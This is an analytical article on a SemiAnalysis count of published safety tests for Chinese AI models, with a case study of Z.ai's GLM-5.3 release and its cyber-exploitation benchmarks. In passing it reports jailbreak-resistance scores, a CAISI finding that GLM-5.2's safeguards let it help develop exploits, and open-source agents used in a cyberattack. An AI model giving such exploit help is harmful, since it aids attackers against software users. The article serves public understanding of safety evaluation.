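# The SemiAnalysis count of published safety tests by Chinese AI developers

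## What the report found and what a published safety test is

The SemiAnalysis count is a survey of how often Chinese AI developers publish the results of safety tests on their models. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, released it in October 2026. Its researchers reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and looked for published safety results that they could match to a specific model. They found such results for 31 models, or 3.6%. The results were available at or before launch for nine models, or 1.1% of the total. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models. Most English readers learned of the figures from Reuters or from summaries of its story, such as China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

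These figures cover only what companies published. China Economic Review noted that companies could have tested their models privately. In *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, an account of the survey on a Russian security news site, Antipov (2026) likewise warned readers not to conclude that the developers ran no internal checks. The 31 and the 813 add up to 844, which leaves 13 releases in neither group.

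The report counts each named model as one release. Each size or dated version of a model family may be a separate entry, so the 857 releases cover far fewer than 857 different systems. A published result is a specific finding about one named model, so a company's general assurance that it tests its models would not qualify. According to ПРАЙМ's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian news agency's retelling of the Reuters story, SemiAnalysis accepted tests of harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), toxicity, privacy, refusals and dangerous capabilities.

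### SemiAnalysis and the argument around the count

SemiAnalysis writes mostly about chips, data centres and the economics of AI. It earns money from newsletter subscriptions, which some articles require, and from selling data and research to investors and companies. Much of its reporting uses data it gathers itself. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, for example, it used its own site-by-site tracking to estimate that developers were building about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia.

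The firm also takes positions on China. In *No Red Flags*, a paid SemiAnalysis article from 4 December, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, and described the contest between the two countries as an "Intelligence War". Readers who pay for this kind of analysis have a professional interest in Chinese AI and American policy towards it, so a stark number about Chinese safety practice will appeal to them. This is a reason to treat the firm's conclusions with care, but a weaker reason to doubt the count, because it concerns public documents and any of the nine companies could correct an entry by pointing to a test report that SemiAnalysis had missed.

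The article appeared in the SemiAnalysis newsletter on 8 October 2026, and Reuters reported it the next day. Its web address contains its thesis, "Beijing will not pace the frontier". The frontier is the group of most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and to pace it means to limit how fast developers advance it. The count was one piece of evidence for this thesis. As Antipov summarised the argument, Beijing speaks more and more about the risks of very powerful AI while models come out faster than public checks on them. A state plan meanwhile aims to raise the adoption of new AI devices and agents above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. SemiAnalysis concluded that China's safety policy currently governs services already in operation more than it governs how fast developers build and release frontier models.

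The count supports this thesis only indirectly. One would expect few published tests if China's government did not want to slow down, but also if companies had no duty to publish and saw little to gain by it. According to ПРАЙМ, the SemiAnalysis article itself describes China's binding rules as aimed mainly at applications and their effects on users.

The report was prompted by *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, which competes with all nine companies. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Amodei argued that the AI industry must slow down, and asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. China's commerce ministry rejected the essay within two days.

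Much of the debate that followed was about whether China would go along with a slowdown, and what it would mean if it did not. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but found Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argued on 6 October that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to secure a mutual deal. SemiAnalysis published a more pessimistic answer two days later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, later reviewed a sequel in which Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation, including mandatory risk assessment, testing and auditing.

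### The nine companies

In late 2022 the United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT a month later. Chinese developers then hurried to build their own language models, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues. The SemiAnalysis sample covers four large internet companies and five younger firms whose main business is AI models.

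- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, reported that developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of them on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.
- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot and the models that run it.
- Tencent, which operates the messaging app WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models.
- Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, makes the Ernie models.
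- DeepSeek became known worldwide in early 2025 for capable models at low cost. In October 2026 it was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing, according to Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*.
- Moonshot makes the Kimi models. Its Kimi K3, from July 2026, scored near the top on coding and on tasks that a model carries out as an agent, Compliance Week reported.
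- Z.ai is the international brand of Zhipu, as TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) explains, and makes the GLM models.
- MiniMax, a Shanghai company, makes language models as well as tools that generate video and speech.
- StepFun, also from Shanghai, makes the Step models.

### What a safety evaluation tests

A safety evaluation tests whether a model produces harm, resists misuse or has dangerous abilities. Evaluations fall into two broad groups, and a developer can do well on one while publishing nothing about the other.

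Behavioural safety tests examine how a model responds to requests. The tester prepares a set of prompts, runs them through the model, and grades the replies. A simple set might include both requests for help with a crime and harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to dispose of old medicines. Without the harmless questions, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December that follows this design, measuring how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public evaluations with one built by the company, which tests whether models still refuse when users try common tricks to get round refusals.

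Those tricks can change a model's results a great deal. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reported tests by the firm Holistic AI on an earlier generation of models. Moonshot's Kimi K2 gave safe responses 81% of the time, but it scored only 42% on jailbreak resistance. Two Qwen models from Alibaba scored 84% and 32% on jailbreak resistance, while MiniMax's M2 scored 100%, level with Anthropic's Claude. The gap between the two Qwen models shows why SemiAnalysis wanted results for a specific model, since a user of one could have learned very little from a good score for the other.

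Dangerous-capability tests examine what a model can do in areas such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, whether or not it would refuse an ordinary user. A tester might give the model software with a known flaw and see whether it can find and exploit the flaw. One example is CyberGym, a benchmark for reasoning about software vulnerabilities. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on it, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

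A high score on a test of refusals is a good sign for safety, but a high score on CyberGym is harder to interpret because the skill that lets a defender find and repair a flaw also helps an attacker find and use it. ChinaTechNews presented the result as a triumph for digital defence. A safety team would ask how much the model could help a criminal with modest skills, and which safeguards limit that help. Product announcements that report capability scores usually don't answer those questions. This matters when reading the SemiAnalysis figures, because a developer can publish many benchmark scores without publishing a risk assessment.

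Either kind of test is a third-party evaluation if someone other than the developer runs it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyber exploits, and they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models in the comparison. However, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist jailbreaks and the hijacking of AI agents better than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

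### System cards, open weights and hosted services

Developers that publish safety results often do so in a system card, a document that accompanies a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A full card covers what the testers tried, how the model scored, often against its predecessor, what the developer changed as a result, and why it judged the model fit for release. Some developers call this document a model card, but on download sites a model card is often just a description page with installation instructions and benchmark scores, and it may contain nothing on safety.

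Even a thorough card is the developer's own account. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison of how companies work with outside testers before launch, notes that OpenAI publishes agreed excerpts from the testers' reports and has the final say over what goes into its system cards. Another company wrote its own summary of the outside findings and let the testers check it for factual accuracy. A published result may therefore be incomplete or biased, but it gives other people a specific claim they can try to reproduce.

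How much this matters depends on how users get the model. With a hosted service, people use the model through the developer's website or programming interface, and it runs on computers the developer controls. If someone discovers a dangerous weakness, the developer can add a filter, block an account or withdraw the model. With open weights, the developer offers the model's trained parameters for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run, modify and share the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Some companies offer the same model both ways, but the download does not include the filters on the company's own website.

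Most Chinese developers publish their weights, according to Luong. Behavioural tests therefore give less assurance about their models. CAISI points out that people who run a model on their own machines can get round its safeguards, however well it resisted jailbreaks in testing. Without safeguards, the only limit is what the model is able to do, so a dangerous-capability test is especially informative for an open-weight model. It is most useful before launch, while the developer can still decide to withhold the weights. The people who depend on such a model may also have no dealings with its developer. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use was hard to track.

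Publishing results lets users, regulators and other researchers check a claim they would otherwise have to take on trust. A business can compare two models before it builds on one, and a researcher can repeat the test and report a different result. The OECD (2025) studied voluntary reports from companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found that developers increasingly see the value of sharing information about how they manage risk.

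When developers don't publish their safety tests, outsiders have to guess what was tested. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions an anonymous claim that DeepSeek tests its new models for dangerous capabilities without disclosing it. The post puts the chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art tests at less than one in five, but has no test report to support or contradict that estimate. Partial publication can also leave outsiders guessing. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the Chinese state research institute CAICT has found high risks in Chinese models but reported most of its results without naming the model, so a company choosing between Qwen and DeepSeek cannot tell which one a given finding concerns.

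## How SemiAnalysis counted releases and matched them to results

There is no widely used standard for how developers should document dangerous-capability tests when they launch a model, so SemiAnalysis had to write its own rules for what counted as a release and how specific a published finding had to be to count as a result. Under those rules, it counted 857 releases, 31 of which had a result. Other reasonable rules would have given a different percentage.

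### What counted as a release

Developers often launch a model in several sizes so that customers can choose between cheaper and more capable versions. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal values it learns in training. Alibaba launched Qwen3 in April 2025 in eight sizes, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. That summer it released updated versions of some of them with "2507" in their names, for July 2025. SemiAnalysis listed every size and every dated version separately, though many people would call them all one model. This helps explain why Alibaba alone has 238 of the 857 entries.

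Counting each version separately makes sense because people download or pay for a particular version, and versions from the same company can behave very differently, as the two Qwen models in Holistic AI's tests did. But a company adds an entry whenever it offers another size, however minor, and each extra entry lowers the rate unless the company also publishes a result for it.

SemiAnalysis counted only models that the nine companies released themselves. Outsiders often take an open-weight model, fine-tune it (train it further on examples of their own) and share the new version. Luong reported more than 100,000 such derivatives of Qwen. Adding 100,000 of them to the denominator would have lowered the rate to about 0.03%, and the drop would have reflected Qwen's popularity rather than Alibaba's safety practice.

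The count starts in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and pools those early releases with the ones from 2026. Readers cannot tell from a single rate for almost six years whether the companies publish more than they used to. As a hypothetical example, if 250 of the 857 releases had come out in the final year and accounted for 20 of the 31 results, the rate would be 8% for that year and 1.8% for the years before it.

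### What counted as a result

SemiAnalysis asked for specific results, ПРАЙМ reported, so a statement that a model is "safety-trained" did not qualify. It describes what the developer did to the model rather than how the model behaved afterwards. A statement that the model refused 950 of 1,000 harmful requests would qualify. So would a substantive finding without numbers, such as a description of how testers got a model to reveal personal data and in what circumstances.

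The definition requires specificity but little else. A single toxicity score is enough to put a release among the 31, and it counts as much as a full system card. Even serious tests can differ greatly in value. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* looked at how eight notable AI labs test for biological risk. The most common tests in the labs' latest model cards were publicly described benchmarks. Models quickly reached the top of the scale on these, and it was unclear what the high scores meant for the actual risk. Many of the other evaluations were so opaque that Epoch AI could say very little about their quality. If anything, 3.6% overstates the share of releases that come with useful evidence about safety.

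It is harder to judge how thoroughly SemiAnalysis searched. A developer can publish a result in a technical report, on a download page, in a blog post, in an academic paper or in a Chinese-language announcement that few people outside China read. China Economic Review, ПРАЙМ and Antipov report the totals, but none lists the places or languages that SemiAnalysis searched, or mentions a public dataset of the 857 entries, which an outsider would need in order to check each one.

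Even without it, we can work out how many results SemiAnalysis would have to have missed for 10% of the releases to have one. The true number would have to be about 86, so SemiAnalysis would have found 31 and overlooked 55. It seems implausible that a search would miss 55 separate reports, but a single report can cover a whole model family, so seven overlooked reports would be enough if each gave results for eight sizes. A few missed reports about single models would therefore change the count little, though a few about large families could change it more.

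### The four classes

SemiAnalysis sorted the releases into four classes. It found results for 31 releases and nothing for 813. For ten, it found a claim that someone had evaluated the model, but no figures. For the other three, it found safety testing mentioned only in press reports or in material for investors.

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published result for the named model | 31 | 3.6% |
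| A claim of evaluation without figures | 10 | 1.2% |
| A mention only in press or investor accounts | 3 | 0.4% |
| Nothing | 813 | 94.9% |

The classes add up to 857, though the rounded shares come to slightly more than 100%.

The strict definition excluded only 13 releases whose developers said something vague about testing. If SemiAnalysis had accepted all of them, 44 releases would have counted and the rate would have been 5.1%. The requirement for figures therefore explains very little of the low rate.

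The requirement that findings be tied to a named model may account for more of the 813. A developer might describe in general terms how it tests all its models and report some findings without saying which model each came from. That document would not meet the definition for any release, so every model it covered could be counted among the 813. The four totals do not show how often this happened.

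### Cases that are hard to classify

The hardest case, and probably the most common, is a launch of several model sizes with one technical report that gives safety results only for the largest. According to Antipov, a result had to belong to a particular version, so in a launch of eight sizes, one release would have a result and seven would not. The definition that ПРАЙМ quotes requires only a named model, and a developer could argue that the family name counts. Antipov's reading fits the rest of the method better, since SemiAnalysis had already treated the sizes as separate models. It also makes more practical sense, because a refusal rate measured on a model with 235 billion parameters is weak evidence about one with 0.6 billion.

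If the report gives separate results for all eight sizes, all eight should count as releases with results, even though they share one document. The 31 releases with results could therefore come from far fewer than 31 documents.

Fine-tuned variants raise a similar problem. A developer may test a general model, publish the results, and then train the model further for coding or medicine. Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the new examples are harmless, so the old results may no longer hold. A strict researcher would rightly list the variant as a release without a result. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models, made by training Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models on R1's outputs. Test results for R1, or for the original Qwen and Llama models, are weak evidence of how these six behave. Someone counting by family would also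 have to decide whether the Qwen-based models belong to DeepSeek's family or Alibaba's.

Some of the nine companies also make models that produce images, video or speech. Most of the tests in the definition make sense for these too, in a different form. A tester might check whether an image model will produce sexual pictures of a real person, or whether a speech model will imitate someone's voice without permission. A safety test makes much less sense for an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that a search engine can compare documents. An embedding model doesn't answer requests, so it has nothing to refuse. If SemiAnalysis included such models, they would lower the rate without telling us much about safety. For example, if 200 of the 857 releases were models that nobody would expect to be tested, and none had results, the rate for the rest would be 31 out of 657, or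 4.7%.

Results in academic journals and results published only in Chinese should both count if they name the model, because the definition has no requirement about where a finding appears or in what language. A journal paper usually takes months to come out, so most of its results will be post-launch. A Chinese-only result counts toward the rate only if the researchers found and understood it.

CAISI's third-party assessment of GLM-5.2 meets every requirement of the definition, but whether it should count depends on what one wants to measure. A business choosing a model would want to count it, because the findings matter to the business regardless of who produced them. Someone studying how open Z.ai is would leave it out, because Z.ai did not publish it.

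SemiAnalysis seems to have counted only results that developers published themselves. China Economic Review describes the finding as one about what developers have disclosed, and the low total also suggests this. Academics and security companies regularly test open-weight Chinese models and publish the results under the models' names, and several did so with DeepSeek's R1 soon after it came out. If all this work had counted, the number of releases with results would probably be well above 31. The 3.6% is therefore best understood as the share of releases for which developers published results. The share for which outsiders have published something is likely higher.

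Results for unnamed models don't meet the definition, even when an outside group ran the test. This excludes most results from the state institute CAICT. According to ChinAI, CAICT released evaluations of 15 models from three companies in July 2025. Even if CAICT had named all 15, and all were in the sample but not already among the 31, the total would have risen only to 46, or 5.4%.

### How the unit changes the rate

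The most serious objection to the 3.6% figure is about the denominator. A reader who thinks of Qwen3 as one model could say that SemiAnalysis made Alibaba look worse by counting Qwen3 many times. Other researchers use larger units. Meinhardt and colleagues compared Chinese open-weight models by family, and Epoch AI looked at each lab's most recent model cards, which is close to treating the lab as the unit.

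One can test the objection by counting Alibaba's 238 entries as, say, 30 families. The denominator would fall by 208, to 649, and the rate would be 4.8% if the number of results stayed at 31. Regrouping Alibaba's many Qwen versions would thus add only a little over one percentage point.

Grouping all nine companies' releases into families would have a larger effect. Alibaba's 238 entries form 30 families, or about eight entries per family. At that rate, the nine companies would have about 108 families, and 31 results would amount to 29%. This is an upper limit for that grouping, because it assumes that no two of the 31 results belong to the same family. Counts for companies with fewer sizes and versions would also probably shrink less than Alibaba's.

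The assumption about the numerator matters because results tend to cluster. If ten of the 31 results came from one report on a single Alibaba family, grouping would count them as one. The numerator would then be 22 and the denominator 649, for a rate of 3.4%, slightly lower than the published figure. The table shows these cases together, and every row except the first is an illustration, not a finding.

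| Assumption | With a result | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published count | 31 | 857 | 3.6% |
| Alibaba's 238 entries are 30 families | 31 | 649 | 4.8% |
| The same, with ten results in one Alibaba family | 22 | 649 | 3.4% |
| All companies grouped into families of about eight | 31 | 108 | 29% |
| The same, with the 31 results in 12 families | 12 | 108 | 11% |
| The denominator needed for half to have results | 31 | 62 | 50% |

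The rate by release is the share of releases with a result, and the rate by family is the share of families with at least one result. Grouping releases into families raises the rate if the average family has more releases than the average tested family has results. This seems likely, since a developer that tests only its flagship adds one result to a family that may have many members. The rate by family could well be two or three times 3.6%, or more.

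A rate that most people would call high is much harder to reach. For half of all families to have a result, there could be at most 62 families, averaging about 14 releases each, and each of the 31 results would have to belong to a different family. The choice of unit therefore affects the exact percentage, but not the conclusion that most Chinese models come without published safety results.

Counting a family as tested when one member has a result would raise the rate, but it would also give credit for the members that have none. If a developer tested one release in a family of ten, the rate would be 10% by release and 100% by family. If every member needed a result, the same family would score zero. Neither the 10% nor the 100% is wrong, but the 10% would be more useful to a company that wants to use one of the smaller models.

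Weighting each release by usage or capability might be better. The 3.6% figure counts all releases equally, but a missing result for a widely used flagship matters more than one for a small experimental model that hardly anyone downloads. The weighted rate could be higher if the companies publish results mainly for their flagships, but SemiAnalysis would need reliable usage figures for hundreds of models to calculate it.

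### The figure for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, which makes them better at mathematics, programming and long tasks. Antipov calls them the most noticeable gap in the survey because 93% have no published results.

The 93% figure does not show that developers disclose less about reasoning models than about others. If 93% of reasoning models have no results, about 7% do, which is nearly twice the overall rate of 3.6%. The 93% may instead cover only models for which SemiAnalysis found nothing at all. In that case, it should be compared with the 94.9% of all releases in that class, and the disclosure rate for reasoning models would still be slightly higher.

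The rate for the other models must therefore be below 3.6%. How far below depends on how many of the 857 releases are reasoning models. If 100 are, about seven of them would have results, leaving 24 among the other 757 releases, or 3.2%. If 300 are, about 21 would have results, leaving ten among the other 557, or 1.8%.

Reasoning models may do better simply because they are newer and many were flagships, which a company would want to document well. They became common only from late 2024, so hardly any date from the years when developers published least. A fair test of whether developers treat reasoning models differently would compare them with other models of the same age and importance.

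Antipov notes that these models are advancing faster than the rest, which makes a 7% publication rate more worrying than it would be for models that hardly change. A published test describes one version at one time. If the next version can carry out longer and more difficult tasks, earlier results may be a poor guide to how useful it would be to an attacker, so the developer needs to test again. Reasoning models also give testers more to check, because a model can refuse in its final answer and still include harmful details in the steps before it. This matters if users can read those steps.

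### Why the count cannot rank the companies

The method can support the claim that someone looking for a developer's own safety results for one of these releases will rarely find any. SemiAnalysis warned against using the count to rank the nine companies.

A company with results for ten of its 200 releases would have a rate of 5%, while a company with results for one of its ten releases would have a rate of 10%, even though the first had published results for ten times as many models. If the first company stopped offering smaller sizes of its models, its rate would rise without any new tests. Ranking companies by their number of results would have the opposite fault of favouring those that release many similar models and cover them all in one report.

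Small differences would also decide the order, because the nine companies have only 31 results among them, an average of between three and four each. One family report with results for eight model sizes could move a company from the bottom of the list to the top. Any specific finding counts as a result, so a company that reported one refusal score for each of five models would rank above one that published a thorough study of its most capable model.

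## Results published at launch, results published later, and the case of GLM-5.3

Of the 31 releases with published safety results, only nine had them at launch. An at-launch result is a finding about a named model, published on or before the model's release day. A post-launch result first appeared after that day. Both count equally towards the 3.6%, but an at-launch result also shows that the developer finished at least some testing before release.

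How much a delay matters depends on what the developer can still change. If a tester discovers six weeks after launch that a hosted model gives detailed help with malware, the developer can quickly add a filter. If the weights are public, the developer can only offer a corrected version, and people who want help with malware have good reason to keep using the old one.

Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* was downloaded 410,074 times in one month, according to its Hugging Face page. At that pace, it would be downloaded more than half a million times in 42 days, the typical delay that SemiAnalysis found. These figures may include many downloads by the same user. The page also lists three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantized ones, which are compressed to run on cheaper hardware.

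### Nine at launch and sixteen later

Antipov reported that another 16 releases received results only after launch. The median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349 days. So even among the few Chinese models that have results, most got them after launch.

The nine results published at launch and the 16 published later add up to 25, six short of the total of 31. The secondary accounts don't explain the other six. SemiAnalysis may have matched a result to a model without being able to tell when the developer published it, as can happen when a developer posts results on a web page that it edits from time to time. Even if all six had been available at launch, the at-launch rate would have been only 15 out of 857, or 1.8% instead of 1.1%.

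The median is less reliable than the totals because it covers only releases that eventually got a result, and a single late report on a family of eight model sizes could supply half of the 16 values.

Developers also had less time to publish post-launch results for recent models. A model released after 27 August had been out for fewer than 42 days when the SemiAnalysis article appeared on 8 October, so a developer publishing at the median pace would not yet have published its results. The number of post-launch results for 2026 models will probably grow a little.

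Six weeks is a long time given how quickly developers replace their models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. A safety result for GLM-5.2 published 42 days after launch would have described Z.ai's newest model for about a month at most. At that pace, a result published 349 days after launch would describe a model several generations old. It could still help people who run the old model, and with open weights there may be many of them, but it would be of little use for judging the models the company was promoting by then.

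### What the at-launch documents covered

Only four of the nine documents published at launch described behavioural safety, according to Antipov. That is about one release in 214. Only three documents included tests of cyber or biological capabilities.

Antipov does not make clear whether those three are among the nine. The sentence about them comes right after one about the at-launch documents, which suggests that they are, but it could also refer to everything SemiAnalysis found. In that case, the number of models with a cyber or biological test at launch could be lower than three, or even zero.

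Four documents covered behavioural safety and three covered cyber or biological capabilities, so at least two of the nine published at launch covered neither. If the three capability documents came out after launch, five of the nine covered neither. These documents must have contained something that SemiAnalysis accepted as a specific safety finding, perhaps a privacy test that the researchers did not class as behavioural, or a test of some other dangerous capability.

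Users can get round the safeguards on open-weight models, so the count of three capability documents is the more worrying figure for these models. Capability tests are also harder to run. A developer can measure refusals with a list of prompts and a grader, but it needs specialists to judge whether an answer about a pathogen would really help someone.

Antipov wrote that GLM-5.3 came closer than the other models to a proper evaluation of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that SemiAnalysis did not consider even GLM-5.3's documentation a full assessment.

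### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, selected security partners would get access in controlled environments. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, regarded the delay as a first for a Chinese lab.

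GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains to post-training, in which developers take a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and train it further on particular skills. In the model card on the download page, Z.ai calls the cyber capability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios reported that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities better by having it practise cyber tasks. Both accounts can be true if Z.ai expected some improvement and got much more. Still, a developer that trains a model to find security flaws has good reason to plan its safety tests before the training starts.

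The accounts also differ on who could use GLM-5.3 during the two weeks. Axios reported that only selected security partners had access. But SemiAnalysis (2026), on its dashboard page about running AI models, said the model was available through Z.ai's API, GLM Coding Plan and ZCode product. ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) likewise reported on 15 August that Coding Plan subscribers could already use it. The research firm Artificial Analysis had scored the model on a general intelligence index by 18 August, which also suggests that access was fairly broad.

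These accounts would be consistent if subscribers got a version with guardrails and security partners got one with fewer restrictions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Z.ai's guardrails as temporary. It contrasts them with OpenAI and Anthropic's permanent requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

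The weights were still missing from Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart ModelScope on 18 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a commentary on an Italian technology site. Z.ai had promised them two weeks after launch, which made them due around 28 August. They were public by 17 September, when CAISI described GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model.

### Which date was the launch

GLM-5.3 launched on Z.ai's own service on 14 August. From that day, subscribers could use the model, and could misuse it if the guardrails failed. For people who wanted to run it themselves, the launch was the day the weights came out.

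Z.ai's benchmark scores count as at-launch results whichever launch date is used, because the company published them with the announcement. The choice of date matters for results published between the two. If Z.ai had released the findings of its safety review with the weights on 28 August, they would have counted as at-launch results for the open weights, but would have come two weeks after the launch of the hosted service.

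If a survey measures from the announcement, a developer therefore gets no credit for holding back the weights to test them. Measuring from the release of the weights leaves out two weeks in which customers were already using the model. Recording both dates would be fairer. If a survey has room for only one, the announcement date suits models that stay on the developer's servers, while the weights' release date is better for a model like GLM-5.3, whose most serious risks come from copies that nobody can recall.

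Z.ai was also limited in what it could publish on 14 August because it announced GLM-5.3 and opened the hosted service before finishing its review. It already knew how well the model could attack software, but it could not yet report how well the strengthened safeguards worked.

### What Z.ai measured

The model card reports three cyber benchmarks. CyberGym tests how well a model finds known vulnerabilities. ExploitGym and ExploitBench go further and test whether the model can turn a vulnerability into a working exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw).

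| Test | Unit | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Share of 1,507 tasks | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | Tasks solved out of 869 | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | Tasks solved out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |
| ExploitBench | Average score on 41 tasks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |

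The names follow the card, though some news reports give the same Anthropic scores to Mythos 5.

GLM-5.3 led Fable 5 on CyberGym by 0.7 percentage points, or about 11 tasks. Z.ai ran its model through the test only once, and a second run could easily have reversed the order. GLM-5.3 was well behind on the exploitation tests, solving about half as many ExploitGym tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol. Headlines about a Chinese model overtaking its American rivals were therefore right only about finding flaws, where its lead was very small.

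The improvement over GLM-5.2 is a stronger reason for concern. With the same base model, Z.ai more than tripled the number of ExploitGym tasks solved and more than doubled the ExploitBench score. A safety assessment of GLM-5.2 would have badly underestimated the capabilities of its successor, released about two months later.

Z.ai reported that it placed the model inside the test environment, gave it no web tools, and let it reach only a short list of internet addresses needed to install basic software. For CyberGym, it also removed records from Git, the system that tracks changes to a program's code, because they could reveal where someone had fixed a flaw. These precautions make the scores more credible.

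In ExploitBench, Z.ai ran each task in three versions and credited the model with everything it achieved in any of them. The 54.4% score therefore measures what the model can do across several tries rather than what a user should expect from one. This is reasonable for a safety assessment, since an attacker can try again and may need to succeed only once.

Z.ai also tested the model on real software. According to ChinaTechNews, its partners included Tsinghua and Nankai universities, several Chinese security firms, and Xuanwu Lab, which belongs to Tencent, another of the nine companies in the count. They found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 projects. news.baeke.info (2026), a technology news digest, reported that the oldest flaw dated from 1981 and that the flaws had gone unnoticed for an average of 26.6 years.

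Outsiders could check few of these findings at the time. Z.ai keeps a public ledger of the vulnerabilities, but it had disclosed only 53 and kept the other 2,383 under embargo. This is normal and responsible, because publishing a flaw before it is repaired would help attackers. But two weeks gave defenders little time to make repairs. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, so many of these flaws were probably still open when the weights came out.

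ChinaTechNews called this work "red-teaming", which can mislead. In AI safety, red-teaming usually means attacking a model to see whether its safeguards fail, but in these trials the model attacked other people's software. The results are good evidence that GLM-5.3 is good at hacking, but they don't show whether it would refuse to help a criminal.

### What the model card leaves out

The card contains no refusal rate, jailbreak results or other measurement of safeguards, and nothing on biological weapons. It does not describe what Z.ai tested during the two-week delay, what the company found or what it changed as a result.

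The technical report that the card asks users to cite covers GLM-5, the first model in the series, and dates from February 2026, six months before GLM-5.3. Any safety results in it would concern a model with much weaker cyber skills, so they could not substitute for results on GLM-5.3.

In its announcement, Z.ai described the staged access, the delay and its promise to strengthen controls, but readers also need to know how well these safeguards worked. Suppose, to use invented numbers, the card had stated that the model refused 70% of malicious requests on 14 August and 95% two weeks later, with no increase in refusals of legitimate security work. People could then have judged whether the delay achieved anything. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell a thorough two-week review from a superficial one.

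GLM-5.3 therefore had a detailed, model-specific result on a dangerous capability at launch, which almost no other release in the SemiAnalysis sample had. The result was on time under any definition, but readers could learn almost nothing from it about whether the safeguards would hold. A survey that records only whether a result exists and when it appeared cannot capture that limitation.

Publishing a capability score without a safeguard score can even make the situation worse, because attackers learn which model to download while defenders learn only that they should worry. Z.ai was still right to publish the capability scores. Anyone can run CyberGym on public weights, so attackers would have found out anyway, and defenders got two weeks' notice. It would have been better to publish safeguard scores as well.

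In a post on X, Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public, it could not control how people modified or used the model. It argued that open models help defenders too, writing that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces". In a case that supports this argument, Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach involving OpenAI's models after guardrails had stopped American frontier models from helping. Defenders studying an attack often have to ask the same questions as the attacker, so strict safeguards can block both.

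Releasing open weights also carries concrete risks. In the week GLM-5.3 was announced, researchers at the security firm Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 on 17 August by warning about open-weight models whose cyber skills are at or near the state of the art. OpenAI sells competing closed models, but his concern is hard to dismiss because GLM-5.3's own developer had delayed releasing the weights for similar reasons.

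### What outside testers found

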